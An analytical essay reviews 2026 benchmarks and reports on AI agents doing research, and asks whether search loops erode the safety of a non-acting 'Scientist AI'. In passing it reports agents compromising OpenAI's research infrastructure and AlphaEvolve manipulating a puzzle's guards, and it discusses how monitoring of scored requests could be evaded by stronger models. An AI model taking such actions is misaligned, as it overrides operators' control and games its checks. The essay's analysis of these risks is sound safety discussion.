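*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one graphics processor and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so weak programming does little to hold back a Researcher with good ideas.

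The eight tasks are new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run gets 40 hours of computing. The Researcher receives scores for its solutions on one set of data, but the final result is measured on a hidden set. The team recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and budget but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

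The main measure is how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

| Model | Multiplier (expert = 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 |

o1's result is the most relevant to the three explanations. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and released it before announcing that it had taught o3 and o4-mini to use tools. In TasteVal, o1 had a capable Coder, a clear score and the same kind of scaffold as later models, but the expert needed only about 7% of the computing budget, or 2.8 hours, to match o1's final result. Older models such as o1 typically just tuned the settings of their first working solution.

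This is good evidence that a loop doesn't turn every strong reasoner into a competent researcher, but weaker evidence that agent training explains why Opus 5.5 did better than o1. Opus 5.5 probably also reasons better and knows more about machine learning, and the test includes no pair of models that differ only in agent training.

Some of the ability seems to be latent. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep writing while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and list conditions for abandoning an experiment, and its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38. But the 95% interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

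Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost, $282 a run compared with $9,123, but its advantage is mostly speed. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, without accounting for computing, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Models also did too little to separate real improvements from chance, which matters a great deal in a long search. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it couldn't easily tell whether an improvement was real.

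To look for originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 final solutions with the published literature. Most of them tuned a known method or combined several, and some changed a component. None contained a component that the model classified as new. Neither did the human solutions, of which 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% changed a component. The test therefore gives no evidence that people are more inventive than models within 40 hours of computing, though it may be too short for either to show invention.

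### Taking the score away

TasteVal's tasks come with a problem and a reliable score, both of which people normally supply to a loop. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score and told the model that a hidden measure existed but not how it worked.

Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models responded by building their own test data in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden set, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

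Having an evaluator therefore roughly doubled the models' results, though with only four tasks, neither drop without it is statistically significant. Comparing the models with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts still had their score. The newer model's behaviour is perhaps more interesting than its result, because setting the measure of progress is part of research autonomy, and Opus 5.0 could partly do this once someone had given it the problem.

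A good score doesn't guarantee progress on longer projects. NanoGPT is a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. *NanoGPT-Bench* (2026), from the company Intology, tested how much of the progress humans had made on such a problem over months could be recovered by three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch. They recovered 9.3%, and used most of their computing to tune settings. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex, but tended to avoid implementing them.

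NanoGPT-Bench and TasteVal use different human baselines, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. TasteVal, where the best model beat the experts, compares agents with one person over 40 hours of computing, while NanoGPT-Bench compares them with months of human progress. A model can be faster than an individual at the first round of improvements and still miss the ideas that a community finds later. The two also tested different agents, so some of the gap may come from the models.

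In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

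The reviewers were impressed by some of the directions the agents proposed, but the agents quickly dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. Their own automated reviews had raised many of the objections the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments.

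These agents could often notice an error, but they were much worse at acting on it, persisting with a hard idea and judging when to stop, which a fixed loop never requires its model to do. The study has only two cases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some team members are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. A different scaffold might have prevented some of the failures, such as the unspent budget.

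### What OpenAI's agents do at work

OpenAI has data on agents doing real research tasks, in two reports with the same main title. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how an AI classifier checked whether agents had succeeded at tasks their researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used a revised method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of success without human help:

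| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. The figures also don't cover tasks that nobody thought worth delegating.

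According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

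The division of labour is changing, however. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited them to people, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They also complained about the agents' judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

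### Is the gap with open-ended research growing?

Kirgis and colleagues expect quick near-term progress on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, but found that agents are still poor at open-ended research. If that progress comes and agents stay poor at open-ended research, the gap between the two will grow. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is much easier to reward a model for passing a test than for choosing a good research direction. Companies can therefore train verifiable skills faster.

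Several recent tests do find weak judgement:

- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers and 50% for guessing.
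- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

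Zhong and colleagues' test counts a good idea that nobody pursued as a miss, and the other tests rely on the taste of a few experts. Still, the tests cover different fields and suggest the same conclusion.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker, because a single set of scores can't show change over time. In TasteVal, the multiplier rose about eightfold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 when the models could see the score and about ninefold when they couldn't. On those four tasks, progress with a visible score carried over almost entirely to work with a hidden one. But the tasks were still well-defined problems with a score, far less open-ended than the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

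OpenAI's figures also indicate that a task's difficulty depends on more than whether a program can check the result. Agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks involving serving code, even though a program can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs. They did far better at watching training runs, which seems to involve more judgement.

Forecasts based on benchmarks can also mislead about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside companies. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The comparison doesn't isolate open-ended work, because real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in many ways.

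Whether or not the gap is growing, it limits how much automation can speed up research. If agents did half of a project a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish only about twice as fast. Kirgis and colleagues make this argument against forecasts of explosive progress. The argument is weaker if agents are also taking over the other half. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI was probably the main cause, though the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment.

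### Could a loop undo the safety of an AI that doesn't act?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an AI that reasons without acting. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving probabilities for its answers. They hope it could speed up science and check whether other AI systems' actions are dangerous. Much the same hope motivated older proposals for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

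The missing search loop is easy to add to a reasoning model in any field where a program can score the answers. The basic cycle takes a few lines of code, OpenEvolve is free, and a run on circle packing can cost as little as $12. The same approach works on parts of AI research, such as speeding up kernels. Not training a strong reasoning model as an agent would therefore do little to stop people from using it for these tasks.

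For less tidy research, an outsider could connect the reasoning model to an ordinary agent that does the work. TasteVal has this structure, and dividing the roles did not measurably reduce performance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself. But Opus 4.8 had agent training even when it only chose experiments, and o1 did badly in the same role.

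TasteVal's results fit two explanations of why o1 did badly, and these have different implications. O1 may have lacked agent training, in which case a Scientist AI might have the same weakness, and having another model carry out its instructions wouldn't fix it. Or o1 may simply have reasoned less well, in which case a much stronger reasoner might direct research as well as Opus 5.5 does, without any agent training.

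Access to the model matters too. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to act as an agent. A company that sells only the model's outputs could watch for thousands of similar requests with scores attached and stop answering them. FunSearch needed well over a million calls for one result, which would be hard to hide. But a better model needs fewer tries, so this protection would weaken as reasoning improved.

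Companies have strong reasons to add agency themselves. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a company selling only a system that answers questions would be at a serious disadvantage.

Withholding agency would still prevent some accidents. In July 2026, agents compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A model that only returns text can't take such actions on its own. But most loops run the code it writes, so they need a secure place to run it. The system around a model can also behave badly even if the model has no goals, as when AlphaEvolve manipulated the guards in the logic puzzle.

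The protection would vary by field, because evaluators are much harder to build in some than in others:

| Field | Possible evaluator | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constructions and formal proofs | A program or Lean | Stating the problem correctly |
| Faster code and small AI models | Measured speed or accuracy | Very little |
| Training methods for large AI models | Full-scale training runs | The cost of computing |
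| Drugs and other biology | Laboratory experiments | Time, equipment and people |
| Choosing research questions | Experts, or a model that imitates them | Experts disagree, and results may take years |

The last row may be changing. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether models could judge the quality of research proposals in management. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance. The researchers then trained models on journals' publication decisions, and these models judged the proposals better than both the leading models and human experts.

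Many fields keep records of which papers journals accept, so people could use them to build evaluators for work that has no natural score. These evaluators would learn what journals accept, which isn't the same as what is true or important, and a search loop could exploit their mistakes.
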